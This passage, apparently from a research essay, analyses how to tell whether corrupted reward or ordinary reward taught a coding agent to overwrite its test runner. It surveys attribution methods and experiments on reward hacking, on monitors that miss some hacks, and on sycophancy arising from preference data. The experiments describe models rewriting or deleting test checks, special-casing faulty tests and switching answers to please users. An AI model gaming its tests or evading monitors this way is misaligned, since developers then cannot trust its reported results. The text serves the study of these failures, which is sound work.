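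Suppose the developers change the weight of one update from 1 to $w$, where 0 means that the learner sees the episode but learns nothing from it. Let $h$ be the history up to and including that episode, $c$ a possible continuation, and $F_w(h,c)$ the result we care about at the end, such as how often the agent overwrites runners. For the continuation that actually happened, the replay effect is

$$F_w(h,c)-F_1(h,c)$$

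The recollection effect is

$$\sum_c Q_w(c\mid h)\,F_w(h,c)-\sum_c Q_1(c\mid h)\,F_1(h,c)$$

where $Q_w(c\mid h)$ is the probability that the altered learner would encounter continuation $c$. If later data don't depend on the learner, as when a model trains on a fixed dataset, $Q_w$ equals $Q_1$ and the recollection effect is just the average replay effect. In reinforcement learning, the policy helps to determine the data, so the two can differ.

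They can even have opposite signs. Rege proves this with a two-armed bandit, a task with two actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability. The learner chooses arm 1 with probability $p$. When the chosen arm gives a reward, the log-odds of choosing it rise by a learning rate divided by the probability of choosing it before the update. Otherwise, nothing changes.

Let arm 1 be overwriting the runner and the other arm be leaving it alone. The learner starts at $p=0.25$, overwrites the runner and receives a reward, which raises $p$ to 0.5. It then makes one more choice, this time with a learning rate of 2. For simplicity, suppose both choices always pay. (Rege's proof has the second arm pay slightly less often, which doesn't affect the signs.) The final $p$ depends on the second choice and on whether the learner learned from the first reward:

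| Second choice | Learned from the first reward | Did not learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the runner | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Leave it alone | 0.018 | 0.023 |

Replay holds the second choice fixed. In both rows, $p$ ends higher without the first reward, by 0.011 on average, because the learning rule reinforces overwriting more when it was less likely. Someone using only replay would conclude that the first reward slightly discouraged overwriting.

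Recollection lets the second choice change. The learner is equally likely to make either choice with the first reward, and $p$ ends at 0.5 on average. Without that reward, the learner overwrites the runner only a quarter of the time, and $p$ ends at 0.267 on average. The first reward therefore almost doubled the final probability of overwriting, mainly by making the learner more likely to overwrite again and be rewarded for it.

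Rege's informal explanation of this result doesn't match the proof. In it, a learner tries the worse arm, gets no reward and therefore switches to the other. But under the paper's learning rule, a reward of 0 has no effect, and the proof starts from a choice that was rewarded.

A learning rate of 2 is very large. Rege also shows that when the learning rate $\eta$ is small and the policy's probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the difference between recollection and average replay is at most proportional to $\eta^2$. This bound is less reassuring for the removal test because the test changes many updates at once. The bound also grows with the number of later rounds and with $1/c^3$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the policy gives to either arm. For an agent that overwrites runners 98.8% of the time, $c$ is at most 0.012 and $1/c^3$ is over 500,000, so the bound is practically useless.

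### What replay can't reveal

Rege proves that even replaying every possible continuation, not just the one that happened, isn't always enough to work out the recollection effect.

The proof uses a learner with two rounds of training. The first update sets an internal number to 0 if it has its normal weight and to −1 if the researcher removes it. In the second round, the environment produces either a 1 or a 0, and the learner's final value is simply whatever it produced. The chance of a 1 is

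$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma x}}$$

where $x$ is the internal number and $\gamma$ is a property of the environment. In the original run $x$ is 0, so the chance is one half whatever $\gamma$ is. Replay doesn't depend on $\gamma$ either. If the second round produces a 1, the final value is 1, and if it produces a 0, the final value is 0, with or without the first update.

But suppose the researcher removes the first update and lets the second round happen again. The chance of a 1 then falls to 0.119 if $\gamma$ is 2 and rises to 0.881 if $\gamma$ is −2. Removing the update has opposite effects in these two environments, but every possible replay gives the same result in both because replay leaves out how the environment responds to a changed learner.

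Logged data can be enough under more restrictive conditions. The learner must affect later data only through its choice of actions, the researcher must know the learning rule and the probability the policy gives to each action, and any continuation the altered learner could encounter must also have been possible in the original run. The researcher can then reweight the logged continuations by how much more or less likely the altered learner would have been to take the same actions.

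The coding agent could meet these conditions, because it influences its problems and test results only through its actions. It would not meet them if the developers tested each version of the agent on separate, unlogged problems and used the results to choose its next assignments in some unknown way.

Even when reweighting is valid, there may be too little data for it. At the starting policy, the agent has a 28% chance of leaving the runner alone ten times in a row. Once it overwrites the runner in 97% of attempts, that chance is less than one in a trillion. A log from late in training would almost certainly contain no such sequence to reweight, so the developers would have to run the training again.

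A simulation might take less compute. Deng and colleagues' SimHack tracks the probability of a correct answer, a hack or something else for each problem, and updates these probabilities by repeatedly sampling outcomes. They fitted it to ten training runs of a small model, then predicted when hacking would reach half of all responses in eight unseen setups with a larger model, with an average error of 11.3% in the median. They tested it on changes such as the order of problems and the learning rate, but not on removing corrupted reward. Because their main environment also counts responses that earn both corrupted and ordinary reward as hacks, the simulator can't currently separate the contributions of the two.

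### Ordinary reward that appears only after the removal

Recollection shows what would happen in a new training run, but that run can contain sources of reward that played no part in the original. Suppose the runner is broken in one assignment in five, and the agent can earn ordinary reward by installing a working one. In the original run, the agent discovers early that its false script earns 1 in every assignment, so it never learns to install a working runner. Suppose also that its code is always wrong. Then every reward that strengthened B, replacing the runner's files, was corrupted.

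The developers retrain the agent and give false scripts a reward of 0. The agent tries other things and sometimes installs a working runner where the old one was broken, which earns ordinary reward. If this happens often enough to match 50 units of training in the earlier illustration, B ends at 0.970, and the removal test implies that corrupting reward wasn't B's function. But ordinary reward never reinforced B in the original run, so nothing else could have been its function.

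This is a case of causal preemption, since corrupted reward kept the agent from finding the ordinary reward. Ordinary reward became an active cause only when the developers intervened. Replay, in which the developers remove the corrupted reward and retrain on the original log, would avoid this problem. That log contains no episodes in which the agent installed a working runner, so nothing in it would make B common.

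The result also depends on how broadly the developers describe the behavior. After retraining, the agent still replaces the runner's files, but it no longer installs a script that always prints "all passed". With the narrower description, the removal test would have given the right answer. However, developers may not know in advance which description matters, especially if they only measure how often the agent edits certain files.

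*Steering RL Training* provides some evidence that corrupted reward can keep a model from earning ordinary reward. In some runs with the loophole, the model gave fewer correct answers towards the end, as plain hacks replaced responses that also solved the problem. When the researchers identified hacks perfectly and either penalized them or screened them out, the models ended up better at programming than models trained without the loophole. Ordinary reward can therefore increase when corrupted reward is no longer available, although in this case ordinary reward reinforced programming, not overwriting.

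Developers can check for this problem by recording how often B led to ordinary reward in each run. If B led to ordinary reward only in the second run, its survival there is not evidence that ordinary reward strengthened it in the first.

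## How can each source's contribution be measured when removing either changes little?

In the two-source illustration, removing either source of reward barely changes B's rise from 0.119 to 0.988, so this test leaves nearly all of the rise unexplained. Other methods can divide the rise between the sources, but in the history where corrupted reward came first, their estimates of its share range from 40% to 98%. The estimates differ because the methods measure different things and only some use the record of the original run.

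### Factorial removal

A factorial experiment tries every combination of its factors. Here that means training the agent with both sources, with each one alone and with neither. From the four results developers can calculate an interaction, the amount by which one source's effect changes when the other is present. Using unrounded values, it is

$$0.988-0.970-0.970+0.119=-0.832$$

Corrupted reward adds 0.850 when it is the only source but 0.018 when ordinary reward is also present. The interaction is the second effect minus the first, which is −0.832. It would be 0 if corrupted reward added the same amount either way, and positive if it added more when ordinary reward was present. A large negative value means that one source can substitute for the other. If each source alone had produced the whole rise, the interaction would be −0.868, so the illustration is 96% of the way to complete redundancy.

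Some rival explanations of B's survival predict an interaction much closer to zero than −0.832. It would be 0 if corrupted reward had done nothing, and −0.029 if the agent had already performed B in 95% of attempts before training. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five runs per condition give an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of −0.832, whereas detecting the effect of a single removal takes thousands.

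However, the sign of the interaction depends on how long training lasts. With 10 units from each source instead of 50, the interaction is +0.12, because updates grow as $p$ approaches 0.5 and each source makes the other more effective. The sign also depends on the scale used to measure the interaction. In units of training, the interaction is exactly 0 because 50 and 50 make 100, and the redundancy comes entirely from the ceiling on $p$.

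Each added source doubles the number of conditions that factorial removal requires, so five sources would require 32. More importantly, the four results can't distinguish the three training histories, so they don't show which source actually made B common.

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have a similar problem, because they often test a component by ablating it (switching it off) and checking whether the output changes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this method systematically misses redundant causes. In one example, either of two neurons is enough to push a third close to the upper plateau of a curve such as the logistic, which also relates $\theta$ to $p$, so ablating just one of the two has little effect. Mueller recommends searching over sets of components, and also activating a component where it is normally inactive to see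 whether it produces the behavior. For sources of reward, the equivalent of this activation test is training on corrupted reward alone.

Mueller adds that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where the effects of components usually add up, so each can be detected. Preemption is better documented, since some components take over when a researcher ablates others.

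### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Members join one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the total rises when they join. A member's Shapley value is their average credit over every possible order of joining. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applied this to machine learning under the name Data Shapley. The members are pieces of training data, and the total is the performance of a model trained on the pieces that have joined. A piece can be a whole source, such as all the patients from one hospital.

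For $n$ sources, the value of source $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S}\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where $S$ runs over every set of the other sources and $v(S)$ is the result of training on that set. In the illustration, $v$ is the final frequency of B and there are only two orders. Corrupted reward adds 0.850 if it joins first and 0.018 if it joins second, so its value is

$$\phi_C=\tfrac12(0.850)+\tfrac12(0.018)=0.434$$

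Ordinary reward also gets 0.434, and together they account for the whole 0.868.

Removing one source at a time meets all three of Ghorbani and Zou's conditions for a fair valuation, although they say it does not. The conditions are that a source that never changes the result gets a value of zero, that interchangeable sources get equal values, and that values for separate performance measures add up. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) also requires the values to sum to the total, and single removal fails this condition. Its values sum to 0.036 here.

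The Shapley value meets that condition by splitting the interaction equally between the sources, which hides the redundancy. Two sources that each raised B by 0.434, whether or not the other was present, would get the same values as the two in the illustration. Anyone who reports Shapley values for this purpose should also report the interaction.

The values also depend on how the developers group the data. If they count the repair assignments as two sources of 25 units each, for three sources in total, corrupted reward's value falls from 0.434 to 0.316, or from 50% of the rise to 36%, although the training is the same.

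The Shapley value's most serious weakness for the question of function is that it uses hypothetical orders. It averages over both orders regardless of which one happened, so each source gets 0.434 in all three histories. That matches what happened when the sources alternated and neither had a head start, but not when corrupted reward came first and preempted ordinary reward. The Shapley value therefore can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption. Wang and colleagues make a similar criticism of retraining-based Shapley values, which measure data's average contribution to models trained on different subsets. That average can differ a lot from the data's contribution to a particular trained model.

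Some newer versions restrict which orders are counted. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) defines the value of data from a given period as its average marginal contribution when all data from earlier periods is already in the training set. In the illustration, this gives corrupted reward 0.850 if it came first and 0.018 if it came second. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) extends the approach to pipelines in which some data derives from other data or from an earlier model, and uses documented dependencies to decide which orders to allow. Both methods need a record of what came before what. With that record and a copy of the policy from the halfway point, developers can calculate each source's contribution in a sequential history without retraining.

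### Tracing the updates

Developers can also follow the updates in the original run one by one. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, a method for doing this. For a given prediction, TracIn adds up how much the model's error on it fell each time training used a particular example. Because each update is small, an inner product of two gradients approximates the change well. On a handwritten digit recognition task, the approximate and actual changes had a correlation of 0.978.

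For a policy, the score of an episode would be

$$\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot g_t$$

where the sum covers every update that used the episode, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, and $g_t$ is the episode's contribution to the policy gradient. The function $f$ is whatever the developers want to explain, such as how often the agent performs B. The inner product is positive if the episode pushed the parameters in a direction that raises $f$, negative if it pushed them in a direction that lowers $f$, and zero if the push made no difference to $f$. Over the whole run, the scores add up to approximately the total change in $f$.

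Tracing is close to the idea of causation as production, because it follows the process that actually changed the policy and leaves out any backup that would have changed it otherwise. Garima and colleagues defend tracing with a case of overdetermination. If a dataset contains near-copies of an example, deleting one is likely to have no effect, even though the copies together are influential. Tracing still credits each copy for the updates it was used in.

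In the illustration there is only one parameter, so the inner product is ordinary multiplication. If $f$ is $\theta$, its gradient is 1 and a unit of training scores $p(1-p)$. If $f$ is $p$, its gradient is itself $p(1-p)$, so a unit of training scores

$$p^2(1-p)^2$$

This is why the sequential histories give shares of 98 to 2 when measured in probability $p$ but 86 to 14 when measured in $\theta$. Saturation reduces the later source's share once in $\theta$ and twice in $p$. At $p=0.970$, a unit of reward has about 1/8 of its peak effect on $\theta$ and about 1/72 of its peak effect on $p$.

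The ranking reverses if $f$ is the odds of B, which rise from 0.135 to 32 in the first half of training and from 32 to 80 in the second. The later source then produces 60% of the rise. A developer who asks why B is so common should use $p$. The odds are more relevant to why the agent so rarely refrains from B.

Wang and colleagues derive the same score from the Shapley value. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, divides credit within each update rather than across the whole run, based on how the model's error would have changed if only some of the examples in the batch had contributed. A single update is small enough that the examples' effects approximately add up, so each example's Shapley value is approximately its own inner product. Each update starts from the parameters the run had actually reached, so the scores depend on the order of training. In a GPT-2 language model, they found that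 general text contributed relatively more early in training, and text related to the target task became dominant later.

These methods are harder to use once training is over. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that In-Run Data Shapley requires developers to choose what to measure before training starts. Developers who first noticed the overwriting in the finished agent would have to reconstruct the updates from a log. The original version of In-Run Data Shapley also assumes plain gradient descent. Many developers use Adam, an optimizer that scales each update according to earlier gradients, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) explains that the method does not carry over directly.

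A version of TracIn that takes less compute uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and calculates every example's inner product at each one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that this may make the estimates less accurate. A more serious problem for the three histories is that this version treats every example as if training had used it near every checkpoint, so it gives the two sources equal scores even if one arrived only after B was common. Garima and colleagues regard ignoring the order as an improvement, because the order would be different in another run. That is reasonable for someone studying a dataset, but a developer studying selection needs to know the order in this run. The developer can fix this by counting each source only at checkpoints from the period when the agent was training on it.

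The table shows the share of B's rise that each method credits to corrupted reward.

| Method | Corrupted reward first | Alternating | Ordinary reward first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Shapley value | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tracing, all checkpoints for both sources | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tracing every update, in $p$ | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| Tracing every update, in $\theta$ | 86% | 50% | 14% |
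| Tracing every update, in odds | 40% | 50% | 60% |

Tracing can't show whether B would have become common without corrupted reward. When corrupted reward comes first, its score is 0.850 whether it is followed by 50 units of ordinary reward or none. Tracing also can't divide the credit within a single episode. The coding agent's code was wrong in 60 of its 100 episodes of overwriting. If all 100 updates had the same effect, corrupted reward produced at least 60% of the change. Whether the other 40% should also be attributed to corrupted reward depends on how one classifies reward that an intact runner would also have given, and inner products can't determine that classification.

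### Using removal to check the scores

TracIn gives an episode credit only for the updates computed from it. In reinforcement learning, an episode also affects which episodes the agent collects afterwards, an effect that recollection includes and replay leaves out. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to include both effects. It defines a training sample's influence as the change in the final policy that would result from leaving out one use of that sample and continuing training, with the altered policy collecting its own data. RL-IF estimates this change without retraining.

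The method tracks the shift in the parameters that results from leaving out the sample. If $d_0$ is the shift at the start of a training round, the shift after update $j$ of that round is

$$d_j = M_j\,d_{j-1} + K_j\,d_0$$

The matrix $M_j$ describes how the shift carries through an update on the same data, and $K_j$ describes how the data changes when a shifted policy collects it. The second term uses $d_0$ because the policy collects each round's data at the start of the round. In the round that contains the omitted sample, the data already exists, so only the first term applies.

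Liu and colleagues tested RL-IF on FrozenLake, a small navigation task, and tracked each sample's influence over two rounds. They used 256 retraining runs to estimate the true effects of leaving samples out. RL-IF's scores correlated with these effects at 0.687, compared with 0.538 for TracIn and 0.461 for RL-IF without the data-collection term. The lead over TracIn is uncertain because TracIn's figure has a standard error of 0.165.

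In two simulated walking tasks, Liu and colleagues instead removed random groups of 4,096 samples. RL-IF's correlations were 0.192 and 0.218, compared with 0.055 and 0.138 for TracIn. Including the data-collection term made almost no difference in these tasks. They link the term's importance in FrozenLake to a higher learning rate and a loss function with much less curvature, but leave open when it matters in general.

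These comparisons treat leave-one-out effects as the correct answer, so a method that matches them perfectly will also fail to detect redundancy. In the illustration, leaving out one unit of training lowers the final $p$ by about 0.00015, regardless of the unit's source or timing. A perfect leave-one-out method would therefore give every unit the same score in all three histories. The scores for all 100 units would add up to 0.015, less than 2% of the rise in $p$.

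TracIn would give early units much higher scores than late ones. Those scores are wrong by the leave-one-out standard, but they correctly show which updates made B common. A low correlation with retraining therefore doesn't count against a method that measures which updates produced a behavior. Removing random groups of units wouldn't separate the two sources' contributions, because each group would contain some of both sources and leave plenty of both behind.

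Leave-one-out scores are more useful for deciding what to change. Liu and colleagues used RL-IF to find and discard samples that hurt training, and reached the same performance with 42.8% fewer attempts at the task on average. But near saturation, any such score may have little to detect. Nautiyal found scores for individual training steps uninformative because the behavior had too little room left to change.

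### Changing the rewards at test time

Developers can also experiment on the finished agent without changing its training. They can prevent corruption, for example by running the tests on a second machine, so that nothing the agent does to its own runner affects the verdict. Or they can leave corruption possible and make the ordinary reward unavailable by giving the agent a runner that needs no repair. In each case, they check whether B persists. The agent has to be able to tell that something has changed, either from the prompt or from the results of its actions. Otherwise, B's persistence shows only that the agent didn't notice the change.

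The agent in the illustration can't respond when the developers close the route, because its only parameter is the same in every situation. It performs B in 98.8% of attempts under every condition. Even an agent trained on corrupted reward alone would still perform B in 97% of attempts after the route was closed. Someone reading this test naively would conclude that corrupting reward had nothing to do with B, even though corrupted reward was the only thing that had reinforced it.

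Selection can favor a trait because of an effect without making the trait sensitive to whether that effect is still possible. Zebras, for example, keep their stripes in a zoo with no tsetse flies to deter. For training to make a policy sensitive to whether B can still produce reward, the policy would usually have to encounter some situations in which B did and others in which it didn't.

We could also make the opposite mistake and credit corrupted reward with strengthening B when it did not. Suppose only repairs reinforced B, but the agent is a language model that had already learned from its training text how graders work. It might overwrite a runner when it sees that this would fool the grader, and stop when told that a second machine runs the tests. B would then be sensitive to the opportunity for corruption, even though corrupted reward had never strengthened it.

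The test measures what the finished policy responds to now, which is a better guide to its behavior in deployment than its training history. It can also check the illustration's assumption that B is a single behavior. If the agent replaces the runner's files equally often whether or not they need repair, one disposition probably covers both kinds of assignment, and it makes sense to divide the credit for it. If the rates differ widely, the agent has learned to tell the assignments apart, and the developers should measure the repairs and the tampering separately.

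## What have experiments found when corrupted episodes are removed?

Removing corrupted episodes has prevented unwanted behavior in some training experiments and barely reduced it in others. Where the behavior survived, it had usually been taught by something the researchers had not removed, such as earlier supervised examples, hacks that their filter missed, or reasoning about how to pass the tests. None of these is ordinary reward for the behavior itself, so the experiments are good evidence for the rival explanations of survival but little direct evidence about overdetermination.

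### When removal works

Nautiyal used reinforcement learning to train a model to produce a planted word, "QZXBT", and knew exactly which episodes had reinforced it. During training, a program selected half of the model's responses at random and added a bonus of 8 to any selected response that contained the word. Retraining without the boosted responses lowered the share of test prompts that produced the word by 0.350, 0.150 and 0.300 in the three runs, while removing other responses at random lowered it by 0.000.

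Nothing but the bonus rewarded the word, so the original run corresponds to training with corrupted reward only, and the retraining corresponds to training with neither source. With no backup reward to hide it, the whole effect of the bonus shows up as a drop. (The bonus isn't corrupted reward in the narrow sense, because the researcher added it and the model didn't interfere with anything.)

In the run with the largest drop, the word still appeared on about 65% of test prompts because the supervised examples had already given the model a tendency to use it, called a prior. A prior is not a second source of reward, and it would remain even if developers removed every reward from the later training. The paper doesn't report how often the model used the word just before reinforcement learning, which would show how strong the prior was.

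These runs also warrant some caution. They used an earlier setup that closely matched the main experiment, except that the bonus was available throughout training instead of only in the first 200 steps. They also predate Nautiyal's checks on each run's integrity, which later caught a run that had silently resumed from an old checkpoint. The three exact zeros are a little surprising too, since runs with identical settings varied widely in the main experiment.

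In *Countdown-Code*, removing supervised examples almost entirely prevented reward hacking, but the researchers left the corrupted reward in place. The model receives some numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test. The reward depends on whether the returned test passes, so the model can also earn it by rewriting the test or changing the target. The researchers separately checked each expression against the original problem, and counted a response as a hack if it earned the reward but failed this check.

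Before reinforcement learning, they trained their models on solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model that occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the returned test, and about 190 of these (1.2%) were hacks. For the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they also tried deleting the hacks from the supervised data and then running the same reinforcement learning, which still rewarded hacking. The table shows how often the model hacked:

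| Supervised examples | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% hacks | Near 0 | 96% |
| No hacks | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The supervised hacks and the corrupted reward each had almost no effect without the other, so the interaction is close to +0.96, compared with −0.832 in the two-source illustration. This is nearly the opposite of overdetermination, because the behavior required both causes.

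The supervised examples made the model just likely enough to try hacking, and corrupted reward then raised the rate from near zero to 96%. Hacking depended on those examples, but they don't explain what training selected hacking for. Similarly, stripes might never have spread if the first few striped zebras had died young, but that doesn't change what stripes did for the zebras that had them.

The researchers also ran an experiment closer to the removal test. They started from the model that had seen the supervised hacks and reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Hacking ended up below 20% in each case, and larger reductions lowered it further. This supports the hypothesis that corrupted reward had made hacking common. Reducing the reward to 0 would have been the same as substituting the reward from an intact test.

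However, these figures leave out the responses that matter most for overdetermination, which are those that rewrite the test but also contain a correct expression. These responses pass the researchers' check, so they don't count as hacks and keep their full reward. Rewriting the test could therefore have remained common among responses with a correct expression without affecting the reported hacking rate.

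Two of the eight models that the researchers trained with reinforcement learning alone, without the supervised hacks, learned to hack. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, hacked in about 60% of its responses, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. The larger model that was trained on o4-mini's hacks rewrote the test almost every time. The two models differ in size as well as training, but the difference in how they hacked suggests that removing the supervised hacks could change the form of hacking without preventing it.

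The researchers also varied the share of hacks among 2,000 supervised examples. In Llama-3.2-3B, another small language model, hacking eventually reached about 80% whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, but it reached that level sooner when the share was larger. Someone who compared only the finished models would wrongly conclude that the additional hacks had no effect. In the illustration, saturation hides the contribution of a second source in the same way.

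In Qwen2.5-3B, the final hacking rate did depend on the share of hacks among the supervised examples. It was about 19% when the share was 5% and roughly 45% to 52% when the share was larger. These rates are all below the 60% the model reached without supervised examples, possibly because most of the examples were honest and made it better at the task. Deleting the whole supervised stage might therefore increase hacking in this model, even if deleting only the hacks would reduce it.

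### When the filter misses some hacks

Filters for real training data will rarely find every hack. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by rewarding both a wanted and an unwanted behavior. The researchers designed a program, called a monitor, to flag only some forms of the unwanted behavior.

In one small environment, a model answers simple questions and earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. On questions about color, it earns an extra 0.1 each time it uses "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor can detect all of these except "indeed". Without intervention, the model learns to use both "indeed" and "actually" frequently. Across six environments of this kind, deleting the flagged episodes almost eliminated the hacks that the monitor could detect, but the models still hacked at a high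 rate in ways that it couldn't detect.

The word "indeed" survives here because the removal was incomplete, although this could easily be mistaken for overdetermination. The answer "A banana is indeed yellow" earns both ordinary and undeserved reward in the same episode. But the model would earn the point for a correct answer with or without "indeed", so only the undeserved extra 0.1 gives the word an advantage.

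Ward and colleagues also trained a larger model in the Countdown-Code environment, using a monitor that could detect only one hack, rewriting the tests to pass trivially. With no intervention, the model used this hack in most of its attempts. When the researchers penalized the hack, the model stopped using it, but in about 26% of attempts it instead deleted the part of the test that checks whether the expression uses each number exactly once. Before reinforcement learning, it had done this in 1.6% of attempts.

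The result suggests that one hack had preempted another. Ward and colleagues point out that a model has less to gain from undetected hacks if it already earns reward from detected ones. In runs where the trivial test kept earning reward, the other hacks didn't become common. Once the penalty made the trivial test no longer worthwhile, deleting the check became a useful alternative.

Another kind of corrupted reward kept the model editing the test to make it pass, though less often, despite the penalty. If a developer had recorded only whether the model made those edits, the removal test would have wrongly suggested that corrupting reward wasn't their function. A backup cause can therefore make the removal test misleading even when no ordinary reward favors the behavior.

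The researchers compared partial with complete removal in a separate experiment without reinforcement learning. They trained a model to imitate recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks. When they deleted a random fifth of the hacking sessions, the model still learned to hack. When they deleted all of them, it hacked on less than about 5% of test tasks. If a prompt explicitly asked for hacks, this second model hacked on roughly 30% of tasks, about the same as before training. Complete removal kept the training from increasing the hacking but did not remove the model's existing tendency to hack when asked. The researchers trained only one model per method and used 99 test tasks, so small differences between methods mean little.

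### Honest answers that still taught hacking

Azarbal and her coauthors removed every hack from their training data and found that the model hacked more after training than before. They gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, simple programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct function would fail the wrong test, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for that one. The researchers counted this as a hack.

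To generate training data, they told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases, and it hacked in 28% of its answers. They then took ten answers to each problem and kept one of the honest ones at random, which left 146 examples. Finally, they trained the model to imitate these examples, but deleted the instruction about passing the tests from the prompts. They also trained it with the instruction left in, and on hacks instead of honest answers:

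| Training data | Instruction kept | Instruction deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers only | Hacking fell | Hacking rose |
| Hacks only | Hacking rose | Hacking rose most |

Training on honest answers with the instruction to hack deleted produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks with the instruction kept. A reader who commented on the work objected to this comparison because, if hacks always appear with an instruction to hack, the model may learn mainly to follow the instruction. That objection doesn't apply to the right-hand column, where the instruction is absent from both kinds of training data. There, training on honest answers instead of hacks led to less hacking, but hacking still rose above its starting level.

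The researchers attribute this to the model imitating the reasoning as well as the answers. In the reasoning that accompanied the honest answers, the model often discussed the tests, and in a fifth of it the model noted that one of the test cases was wrong. In one example, it considered adding a conditional to get around the incorrect tests before deciding to write the function properly. With the instruction deleted, the model learned to reason this way without being asked, and on new problems the reasoning more often ended in a hack.

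This resembles the case in which ordinary reward strengthens a whole routine, including the overwriting. Each example was kept because its outcome was honest, but imitation also strengthened the reasoning that came with it. The removal was incomplete, though a filter that checked only final answers could not have completed it.

The model may also have picked up the tendency from subtle patterns in its own output that have no visible connection with tests. To check this, the researchers trained other models on the same answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which both hacked a lot to begin with. But in every model, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. Patterns that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up can't explain all of these results. Several commenters plausibly suggested that the honest answers discourage hacking while the reasoning encourages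 it. Hacking would then fall in models that already hack often, because there is more of it for the honest answers to correct.

One commenter suspected that the filtering had removed the problems where hacking comes most naturally, and that in the remaining problems, talking about a hack might be the most hack-like thing a model could do. The commenter predicted that keeping a single honest answer per problem would at least halve the effect in other models, but the researchers had already selected the data that way. Another commenter doubted that an automatic judge could identify every hack. Azarbal replied that she had inspected many of the answers herself and removed two or three hacks the judge had missed. The effect had also appeared in a multiple-choice version of the task, which didn't need a judge.

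The most direct test of the explanation would be to train on the honest answers without their reasoning. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable, but the published results don't include it. The results also come from a single type of programming task, and the researchers think this mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain why the leading models hack today.

Changing the prompt between generating answers and updating the model can matter as much as which answers the data contains. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that such a change can also reduce misbehavior, but only with a suitable contrast between the two prompts. Encouraging misbehavior when generating the answers and deleting the encouragement for the updates increases it. A removal test would therefore need to use the same prompts in the runs with and without the corrupted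 episodes.

### A behavior with no corrupted episodes to remove

In all of these experiments, the researchers could point to some episodes or reasoning that resembled the unwanted behavior. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied a case in which this wasn't possible. The behavior is sycophantic agreement, in which a model answers a question correctly and then switches to a wrong answer because the user objects. They measured it with 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 11 objections of varying force.

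In OLMo-3-7B, an openly documented language model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training, a stage that shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Blank and colleagues found no pair in the data in which a model gives in to a mistaken objection. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 of those. In those 11, both answers comply with the user's request, and the preferred one is simply better.

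The cause was a difference between the models that had written the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a small model wrote the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to agree sycophantically. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues repeated the training with 15 different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

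Training the model to imitate only the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase. The model therefore mostly learned a contrast between two writers, which isn't visible in any single answer.

The researchers used a method to estimate which examples promote sycophancy, then removed as many as 60,000 of them. This had only a weak effect on sycophancy, although the same method works well for other behaviors. Training on the pairs that another method had selected as most likely to promote sycophancy gave nearly the same result as training on a random selection. In Nautiyal's experiment, by contrast, removing the boosted responses had an effect, while removing the same number of other responses did not.

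Like each mill that polluted the creek in *Warren v. Parkhurst*, each pair contributes a little, and no small group of pairs is necessary. If the behavior survives filtering, that again suggests the removal was incomplete, but here no natural boundary separates the pairs the developers should remove from those they should keep.

The increase in sycophancy also probably doesn't give the behavior a selected-effect function. The model never gave in to a user during the preference training, so no effect of giving in could have helped preserve the behavior, and no reward at this stage selected for it. The increase looks like a by-product of training on something else.

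Even when a few episodes are responsible for a behavior, they can be difficult to find. Nautiyal tested whether gradient-based scores could identify the responses that had received the bonus. Several did so at more than four times the chance rate. But a ranking based only on gradient size, which took no account of the behavior, reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance. In two of the three runs, it was at least as accurate as any score that targeted the behavior.

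GRPO learns only from groups with unequal rewards, and the bonus often created such groups. Training steps with many of these groups therefore had large gradients. Among the early steps that did cause updates, every method performed close to chance because it scored all responses in a step alike.

Scoring each response separately didn't solve the problem. One measure scored 0.624 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, then fell to 0.526 when Nautiyal generated new responses from the same model. The gradients for the planted word were more consistent across runs, so scoring individual words may be more promising than scoring whole responses. That would help less with a behavior like sycophancy, which isn't marked by any particular word.

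### Crossing corrupted and ordinary reward

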